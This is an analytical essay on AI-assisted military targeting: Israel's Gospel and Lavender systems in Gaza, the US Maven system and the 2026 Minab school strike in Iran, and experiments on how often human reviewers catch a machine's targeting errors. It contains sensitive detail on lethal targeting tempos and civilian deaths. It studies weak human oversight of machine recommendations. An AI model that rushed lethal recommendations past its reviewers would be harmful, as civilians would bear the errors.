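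Both systems appear to label a man as a militant if his data closely resemble those of men whom analysts have already labelled as militants. Israel has not disclosed which data it uses. A study of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel was trained on what analysts had judged to be targets but not on what they had examined and rejected, because they had discarded that material. With few examples of rejected targets, such as a bakery briefly mistaken for a weapons store, the software is likely to repeat mistakes that analysts had already corrected. The military may have fixed this since.

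Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the division's "machine" produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, and that the military attacked half of them. It had previously produced 50 targets a year. A lecturer interviewed by the US broadcaster NPR gave a lower figure for the Gospel, 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, or about 18 a day. Kohavi may have been counting everything the division produced. The lecturer estimated that 20 intelligence officers would find 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, so even the lower figure is at least 50 times their rate.

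By early November 2023 the division had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza, and in December the military said it was striking as many as 250 a day. It is unclear how many of these targets began as recommendations from the Gospel. Another program, Fire Factory, matches accepted targets to aircraft and munitions and proposes a schedule, which reduces hours of planning to minutes. When software both finds targets and plans attacks, the analyst between those steps is the slowest part of the process, so any demand for more strikes puts pressure on the analyst.

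### Twenty seconds per name

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and shared them with *The Guardian*. According to the officers, Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men. Staff had checked a sample of its names and found about 90 per cent correct, and the military then approved the system for wide use. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval. *+972* reported that the check was mainly to make sure the target was a man.

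If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 men who did not belong on it. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman listed by mistake, but none of these men. A better check was possible, because whoever calculated the 90 per cent figure from the sample must have compared the names with other evidence.

At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, the work would take 18,500 hours, or 116 shifts for 20 reviewers. That is slow for a war, but a larger staff could have finished in weeks. By the officer's own figures, checking 60 names a day at 20 seconds each took 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of the shift, the officer could have spent longer on each name, so the short check may reflect what superiors expected.

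The officer spoke of spending 20 seconds "at this stage", which could refer to a stage of the war or to one step in a longer process. If it was one step, someone else may have examined the evidence before or after. *The Guardian* reported that in earlier wars, officers had discussed whether a person was a legitimate target and a legal adviser had approved the decision. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, this process became much faster, under pressure to find more targets.

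Another officer defended the practice, saying that in wartime nobody has time to check every identification carefully, so it was acceptable for the AI to be wrong sometimes about junior militants. It is reasonable for an army with too few analysts to spend more of their time on senior commanders, but the harm from a wrong identification does not depend on the supposed militant's rank. The officers said that the military preferred to attack junior militants at home, where they were easier to find, and that it typically used unguided bombs that destroyed the whole house. A mistake could therefore kill a family that had no connection to either group.

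The Israeli military called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the military's own further restrictions.

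The military's denial is partly compatible with the officers' accounts. The military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did, and some staff may not have followed a rule requiring independent examination. A list of candidates also differs from a list of confirmed operatives. The accounts conflict mainly over whether software picked out the men in the first place. Later that month, *The Guardian* reported on a recorded 2023 talk by an official of Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that developed the Gospel. The official described a machine-learning tool that finds dangerous people by their similarity to people already on a list, said that the military had used it in Gaza in 2021, and stressed that people made the decisions. The talk makes it hard to believe that the military had no such tool, but it does not show how carefully anyone checked the results.

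In 2026 the newspaper *Haaretz* obtained internal military documents about another system, Server in the Sky, which runs on computers inside Hermes drones. It detects and classifies targets in the drones' video and determines whether to send the information to command centres, the air force or ground troops. *Haaretz* reported that the military used it extensively in Gaza and later over Iran. The documents are firmer evidence than anonymous testimony, but they concern a step before human approval. If software selects which detections reach a command centre, the officer there can refuse a bad target but may never see the footage that would have cast doubt on it.

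Six accounts are reasonable evidence that some officers approved names with almost no scrutiny, but weak evidence of how common this was, because nobody outside the military can tell how typical the six were. The number of listed men the military attacked is also disputed, as is whether the error rate in the sample held for the whole list. Logs of what each analyst opened, and for how long, could settle much of the argument, but Israel has not published any.

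### A target every 86 seconds

The US figures for Iran are higher than Israel's 250 a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. *The Independent* first reported the declaration, and Task & Purpose confirmed it was authentic.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a figure of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours for the first day of the war, 28 February 2026. It does not attribute the figure to a named official, and because it is describing a joint attack with Israel, the figure may include Israeli strikes. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command before Admiral Cooper, said that the command had built a system able to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours" and that Cooper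 was using it against Iran (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

These rates allow a rough calculation of the staff that a real review would need. Suppose each team reviews one target at a time, around the clock, and has to keep up with the strikes:

| Rate of strikes | One target every | Teams needed at 5 minutes per target | Teams needed at 30 minutes per target |
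|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 in 96 hours | 2.9 minutes | 2 | 11 |
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 4 | 21 |

If each team works an eight-hour shift, covering the whole day takes 63 teams instead of 21. With five people in a team, that is 315 people, a lot for one headquarters but not for the US military. The speed therefore doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. The political theorist Elke Schwarz said that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time for meaningful verification, according to MyJoyOnline. They are right if a few people had to do all the reviewing during the strikes, but neither the number of reviewers nor the time they had is public.

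The calculation also assumes that the review took place during the strikes. For many targets, staff had probably done most of it earlier. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command maintains a list of targets in Iran that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours of team time. Five teams working eight-hour days could do that in 13 days before a war, leaving only a last check for the day of the strikes. O'Connor notes that Cooper reportedly warned the White House in July that few targets remained on the list, which suggests that the early strikes relied heavily on targets prepared in advance.

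Preparation helps less with targets that forces find during the fighting. Kurilla's word "dynamically" suggests that the system handles many of these, and Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. The Pentagon has not published how many of the first 2,000 targets were found during the fighting. The earlier review of an old target may also be out of date.

Pentagon leaders have answered questions about speed by pointing to the human who gives final approval. Defence Secretary Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop", although the published directive contains no such requirement. Neither statement describes how closely anyone examined a target.

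The military may not be able to tell afterwards which strikes involved AI. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and *The Independent*, quoted a military spokesperson as saying there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used it. If that is correct, the Pentagon cannot compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI recommendations, so it has no good basis for saying that its reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

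### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a pharmacy beside it. Airwars (2026), a research group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had carried out the attack with two cruise missiles.

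Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Early Western reports ranged from about 165 to 180 deaths, and O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. The best-documented figure is 157, which the UN mission also reached. Airwars spent months identifying the victims by name, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. It found 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of them school staff.

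The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. In 2022 new walls separated a building that is now a medical clinic from the rest of the compound. Public evidence that children used the site had therefore existed for years when the missiles hit. Albergotti notes that an internet search could have found the school, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

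US targeting records still described the site as an IRGC facility. Some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. One reason may be that Iran's navy was a low priority. US officials believed the site was a naval base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a *New York Times* report carried by Oman Observer. When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery.

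The site then got past several reviewers. Former military leaders told Albergotti that it would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance and open to legal scrutiny, and that reviewers would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Without that comparison, a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the label. The former leaders were describing usual practice, so their account doesn't show what the reviewers of this target did.

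### The warnings

Senior commanders had warnings that the reviewers may not have seen. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's program for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Staff put the targets on the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

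The warnings apparently concerned the age of the intelligence, so a commander who read one would have learned that the record was old but not that the building was a school. If hundreds of targets carried the same warning, the school's would not have stood out. Still, checking them all might not have taken long. If 400 of the first day's 1,000 targets carried a warning and a team needed half an hour to check each one, ten teams could have finished in 20 hours.

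Commanders could also have left the flagged buildings for later in the war. They had some reason to strike a naval base early, since surprise is greatest at the start and crews may leave once the bombing begins. But that reasoning applies to known bases, and the warning meant that nobody had recently confirmed what this site was.

The warnings also matter legally. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A commander who dismissed a warning that the intelligence needed another check will find it hard to argue that relying on it was reasonable. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

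The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Convicting an individual would be harder, because a commander who believed the site was a base did not intend to attack a school.

### What the software contributed

Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build target lists. They said analysts missed subtle changes in the images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to record it. They also said AI probably would not have made the same mistake. In May, Lyngaas wrote that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any role.

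Bloomberg's later investigation drew on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. As EconoTimes summarises it, Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day because the military's records still labelled it an IRGC facility. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

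These accounts are mostly consistent. People made the original error and failed to correct it, and the software then quickly passed it on in a form that some users trusted too much. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry than Albergotti's, so their account of Maven's role deserves more weight, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting and that he believed a person had made the final decision. His personal assessment is compatible with both accounts.

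Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If Maven displayed the label in the database and ranked the site accordingly, it did what the Pentagon had bought it to do, and Palantir may be right in that sense. But a program that ranks a ten-year-old record as highly as a fresh one is poorly designed for choosing targets, whoever asked for it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

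Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Claude does not directly create targets, according to the *New York Times* report carried by Oman Observer. It might still have summarised documents about the site, and a summary that omitted the date of the intelligence would have made the record look more reliable. There is no public evidence that this happened.

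Overworked people can make similar mistakes without AI. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board, and investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors.

### An inquiry without published findings

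The military knew early that it had probably hit the school. Cohen reports that within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, which was to interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

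A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April, which Central Command kept. On 19 May Cooper told lawmakers the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Representative Jason Crow asked in October for a release date. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November. By 26 November the Pentagon had still released nothing, according to O'Connor.

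An official explained part of the delay by telling Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, so they needed further examination. That is plausible for a record that had been wrong for about a decade, but it does not explain why Congress could not see the April report in the meantime.

Hürriyet Daily News reports that President Trump first blamed Iran for the attack. By July, Trump accepted that old intelligence or a US mistake might have been the cause, but told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report".

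The military has also not carried out the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered it. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of the sources disagreed.

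This dispute mattered to any officer still approving strikes in June. If the school's record was wrong because nobody had transferred the analysts' observations to the main database, other records may be wrong for the same reason. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from their interviews, although the material could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes.

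### Two ways for approval to fail

If the six Israeli officers are right, approvals in Gaza failed because people barely looked at each name. At Minab, the reviewers who checked the target shortly before the strike may have looked carefully and still had no way to discover the mistake. It was a shared-data error, one that review cannot reveal because the machine and its reviewers rely on the same records. Maven and the reviewers both started from a record that described the school as an IRGC facility, so their agreement added no evidence that it was one, even if it looked like confirmation.

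More time would therefore have different effects in the two cases. Suppose that, out of 1,000 targets, analysts misjudged 20 despite contrary evidence in the folders, and another 20 rest on outdated records that nothing in the folders reveals. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each folder instead of 20 seconds might find most of the first 20, but would find none of the others without a new image or another source from outside the folder.

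In practice, the two cases are less distinct. Lavender's errors may also have come partly from bad data. If so, reviewing the same data for longer would not have revealed them all. At Minab, the mistake was hidden only from people who saw nothing but the label. Some analysts had already noticed the walls and the playground, commanders had messages that the intelligence was old, and people with an internet connection could have found the school. The reviewer in the last 48 hours may have had no way to question the record, but the commanders who bypassed the warnings could have ordered a new check or taken the site off the first day's list.

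## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Human approval reduces harm only if reviewers reject the software's wrong suggestions more often than its right ones. No armed force appears to have published how often its targeting staff reject either kind. Researchers have begun to measure this, mostly with volunteers and simplified tasks. A small model helps show what their results would mean for a list of targets.

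### A model of review

Suppose software suggests N targets and a share p of them are wrong. Reviewers reject each wrong suggestion with probability d and each valid one with probability f. They therefore approve Np(1 − d) wrong targets and reject N(1 − p)f valid ones. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 suggestions, 10 per cent of them wrong. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What reviewers do | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets lost | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
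|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| d = 30%, f = 5% | 70 | 45 | 7.6% |
| d = 90%, f = 5% | 10 | 45 | 1.2% |
| d = 90% for half the errors and 0% for the other half, f = 5% | 55 | 45 | 6.0% |
| Reject a fifth of everything at random | 80 | 180 | 10% |

Out of 100 machine errors, reviewers who catch 90 per cent wrongly approve 10, compared with 70 for reviewers who catch 30 per cent. These figures assume that the evidence in front of the reviewers could reveal every error. In the fourth row, half of the 100 errors are shared-data errors, like the outdated record behind the strike at Minab, and the reviewers' evidence cannot reveal them. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the other errors therefore approve all 50 shared-data errors and 5 of the rest, a total of 55 wrong approvals.

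The last row gives a reason not to judge reviewers by how often they reject targets. The reviewers in that row reject 200, but the list they approve is exactly as unreliable as the one they received, because review improves a list only when d is larger than f.

The model does not account for the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake. A wrong approval can kill a family. Losing a valid target may matter little, or it may allow a launcher to fire that night.

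### Cadets, the public and wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on a military-style task, tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then saw advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

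People changed their answer in 23 per cent of rounds. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. It was about 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence: people with a little knowledge think they understand the technology but don't yet recognise its limits. The differences are modest, and because the measure counts every change of mind, whether the advice was right or wrong, it shows how much people rely on the machine rather than how well they catch its errors.

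Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, came closer to measuring d. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could find the answer by looking carefully at the picture.

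When the AI was wrong, cadets switched from a right answer to its wrong one in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), and members of the public did so in 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures, 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for the public, but those are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible.

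The 8.3 per cent leaves out rounds in which a cadet had already made the same mistake as the machine and had nothing to switch, so it does not show that cadets catch 92 per cent of the machine's errors. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. If they did equally well in the rounds that counted, wrong advice would have matched their own error about 23 per cent of the time and overturned a right answer another 8 per cent, which puts d at roughly 69 per cent. On this estimate, cadets let through nearly three times as many wrong suggestions because they had misidentified the target themselves as because they deferred to the machine.

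The study's figures for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right, also need to be read with care. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's, and conclude that people discount correct advice far more often than they accept incorrect advice. But they define following advice as switching to it, and they seem to have included rounds in which correct advice merely confirmed the cadet's answer. Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would give about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516.

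A rough correction to f is possible. The AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258, and cadets did not switch in 229 of them. If 77 per cent of the cadets' first answers were right, the cadet already agreed with the AI in about 199 of those 229 rounds. In the other 30, the cadet refused good advice, so f is about 12 per cent. With this f and a d of 69 per cent, reviewers in the model would approve about 31 wrong targets and lose more than 100 valid ones.

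The comparison between cadets and the public does not show that military training caused the difference. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of public exposure to AI. The cadets were also more likely to have studied science or engineering, and they were much better at the task. The public got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Kahn and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, but they accept that they cannot prove its cause.

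The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the aid as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished the two. Paying attention to testing is generally sensible, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. In a war, test results from different terrain could mislead an officer in the same way.

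### How far this carries over to targeting

The cadets will soon be junior officers, which makes them better stand-ins for targeting staff than the general public. Their task was much simpler than validating a building as a target. They compared a picture with a guide to three features (wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape), and nobody would die if they were wrong. A reviewer with half an hour and several kinds of evidence might do better.

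Other differences suggest that real reviewers would do worse. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an analyst who opens an image with a box already drawn around a "rocket launcher" has no earlier answer to defend. The experiment also tested only the effect of wrong advice, not errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. If software normally warns of schools near a target, an officer may take the lack of a warning to mean that there are none.

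The machine in the experiment was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. Researchers who want to observe mistakes have to make their machines unreliable. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment with 35 trauma clinicians, set the simulated AI's accuracy at 75 per cent to produce enough errors to study over-reliance, but not so many that the clinicians would stop trusting the system.

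So reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors (d) as the share of wrong suggestions (p) falls. Suppose developers improve the targeting software in the model until only 2 per cent of its suggestions are wrong, and reviewers, because they now rarely see a mistake, catch 40 per cent of the errors instead of 90. They would approve 12 wrong targets out of 1,000 suggestions, up from 10. The better software would not have made the process safer, though fewer valid targets would appear among its suggestions only by luck.

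### What time pressure does

Most reviewers of targets are professionals, so studies of experts doing their own work are useful even when they come from medicine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. For half of the images in each round, they had only ten seconds.

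The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold, which matters for a DNA test, but the second was on the wrong side after the AI gave a wrong estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. In another 29, correct AI advice led the expert to change a wrong answer to a right one. At this threshold, the AI's advice introduced more errors than it corrected, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

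The 7 per cent cannot be used as a value for 1 − d, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in 140 of them, for example, it would have misled the experts in 27 per cent of those. Ordinary inconsistency may also explain some of the 38 cases, but no group of experts repeated the task without the AI to show how many.

The experts made this mistake equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 assessments each, but with so few mistakes the study could easily have missed a real difference in frequency. When they made it, their estimates missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. Their reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate).

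Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied less. A hurried person may accept advice because there is no time to check it, or ignore it because there is no time to read it. In targeting, accepting the advice seems more likely when approving takes one click and refusing takes an explanation. Ignoring it seems more likely when the person already has an answer and the machine interrupts.

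The closest parallel to the pathologists' task is estimating civilian harm, where a threshold can also determine what happens next. Overall, the pathologists gave their own first estimate a weight of about 0.55 and the AI's about 0.44. Suppose an officer thinks 30 civilians are near a target, the software estimates 10, and a senior commander must approve any strike that puts more than 25 at risk. If the officer weighted the two estimates as the pathologists did, the result would be about 21, and the case would never reach the commander. A check for blind acceptance would miss the problem, because the officer would have accepted neither the machine's number nor its recommendation.

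A countdown is an imperfect imitation of pressure at work. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases, and the same is true of a targeting desk with a long queue. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) measured the rates of correct and false alarms among members of the public who classified objects on a simulated radar display at different workloads. According to the paper, people under high loads may skip steps of the procedure or fail to classify every object.

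d and f are the right quantities to measure because both can change with the length of the queue. A value of d measured on the tenth target of a quiet morning may not hold for the two-hundredth on the first night of a war. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgment as a finite resource. If they are right, a commander who adds 50 easy targets to an officer's shift also makes the officer worse at judging the hard ones. The radar volunteers' exact rates would not carry over to targeting staff, because the volunteers classified the objects themselves, while targeting staff review a machine's answers.

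### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, when they had very little time and the machine was wrong. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its friend-or-foe identification system, which is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a series of machine and human failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice of using the automated settings by default made the problem worse.

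Automation bias may not fully explain these deaths, because closer attention might not have prevented them. Suppose an operator's screen shows a track marked as a threat and no friendly signal from the aircraft. If the operator has no other source, they have the same evidence as the machine, and a faulty friend-or-foe system leads both to the same error, which comes at least partly from the shared data. The operator could still have known that the machine sometimes made this mistake, or that friendly aircraft were expected nearby.

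The default also came from the organisation, not from the operator's psychology. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures for any decision-support system require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the people who wrote the procedures are responsible for the resulting errors. They suspect this was true of Lavender, and think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. An experiment on individual volunteers cannot detect this cause, because the volunteers have no superior who wants the queue cleared.

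Two accidents cannot provide a value for d. Crews may have correctly overruled the Patriot many times in the same war, and nobody would have investigated because the aircraft landed safely. The accidents do show that trained crews can fail to stop a machine's error when lives are at stake, which an experiment with pictures of aircraft cannot show.

### When people reject good advice

The largest published experiment with military personnel on a targeting task provides evidence against automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would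 cause high collateral damage.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detail about the evidence. Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for repeating, without testing it, the claim that people will rubber-stamp a machine's targets, but also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

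This is the best evidence against the view that officers automatically defer to software. The participants come from the right population, the screen is realistic, and the sample is more than eight times the size of the West Point one. But it does not provide d or f, because comparing approval rates for two sources does not show whether people reject the right cases. Suppose participants approve 60 per cent of the machine's suggestions and 70 per cent of the human officers'. If they rejected the extra tenth of the machine's suggestions at random, they stopped some errors and lost valid targets in the same proportion. If they rejected the weakest cases, their suspicion improved the list. And if the machine was less reliable than the officers, approving fewer of its suggestions was sensible and not a sign of aversion.

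The disappearance of the gap is ambiguous for the same reason. More detail may have helped people recognise good suggestions, or reassured them about good and bad ones alike. The abstract supports the first reading, since it reports "more thoughtful evaluations" of the machine's recommendations. According to a reader's comment on the blog Schneier on Security, the paper's tables also show that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. A blog comment is a weak source, but if it is accurate, whether a suggestion is approved could depend on who reviews it, regardless of the quality of the evidence.

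The Israeli result and the accounts of officers who described spending 20 seconds on each name in Gaza can both be true, though they are hard to reconcile. A participant in a study knows that researchers are watching, has no queue of names to review, and may have heard about the controversy over such systems. An officer who has approved dozens of names a day, under pressure from superiors to find more, may have lost the suspicion they would have shown in a survey. The experiment is better evidence of how soldiers first react to machine advice than of how they treat it after several weeks of war.

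Some people may ignore the machine. After a pilot study in which participants made moral decisions in realistic battlefield simulations, researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre questioned the usual assumption that people always give a tool's data some weight, and recommended more controlled experiments. The Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes a series of experiments from 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot while software labelled objects on their screens. It notes that little evidence supports the common assumption that such labels reduce errors. If a reviewer ignores the machine, d and f depend entirely on how well that person would do alone.

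Rejecting a machine's output can also lead to wrongful deaths. Before the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected this output. Aversion can therefore do more harm than losing a few valid targets. Its effect depends on whether the machine recommends attacking or holding back, and the experiments with strike recommendations don't show how people respond to warnings.

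The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a less harmful case from tests in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put AI assistants in fighter jet cockpits. At least one pilot, convinced that the assistant would endanger the flight, switched it off before it could help.

### When the machine makes the better plan

The US Air Force has compared software with military staff in a series of trials called DASH. In one trial, the best software did so much better than the staff that people may seem to be the weaker part of the process. Officials cite the trials as evidence for faster decisions.

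The second trial, in the summer of 2025, involved choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software answered in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent.

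Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, whose team led the trials, was more cautious. The general told The War Zone that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the machine's options would have worked, the general said. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The general expected that a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

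In the third trial, held in September 2025, staff from the United States, Canada and Britain devised courses of action, which are plans that combine aircraft, weapons and support. They took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97 per cent, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's original release.

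These figures compare plans made by people with plans made by machines. The release does not report how often people noticed the flaws in a machine's plan, so the trial is evidence about p in the model but does not measure d or f. It also compares the best of the tools with typical staff performance.

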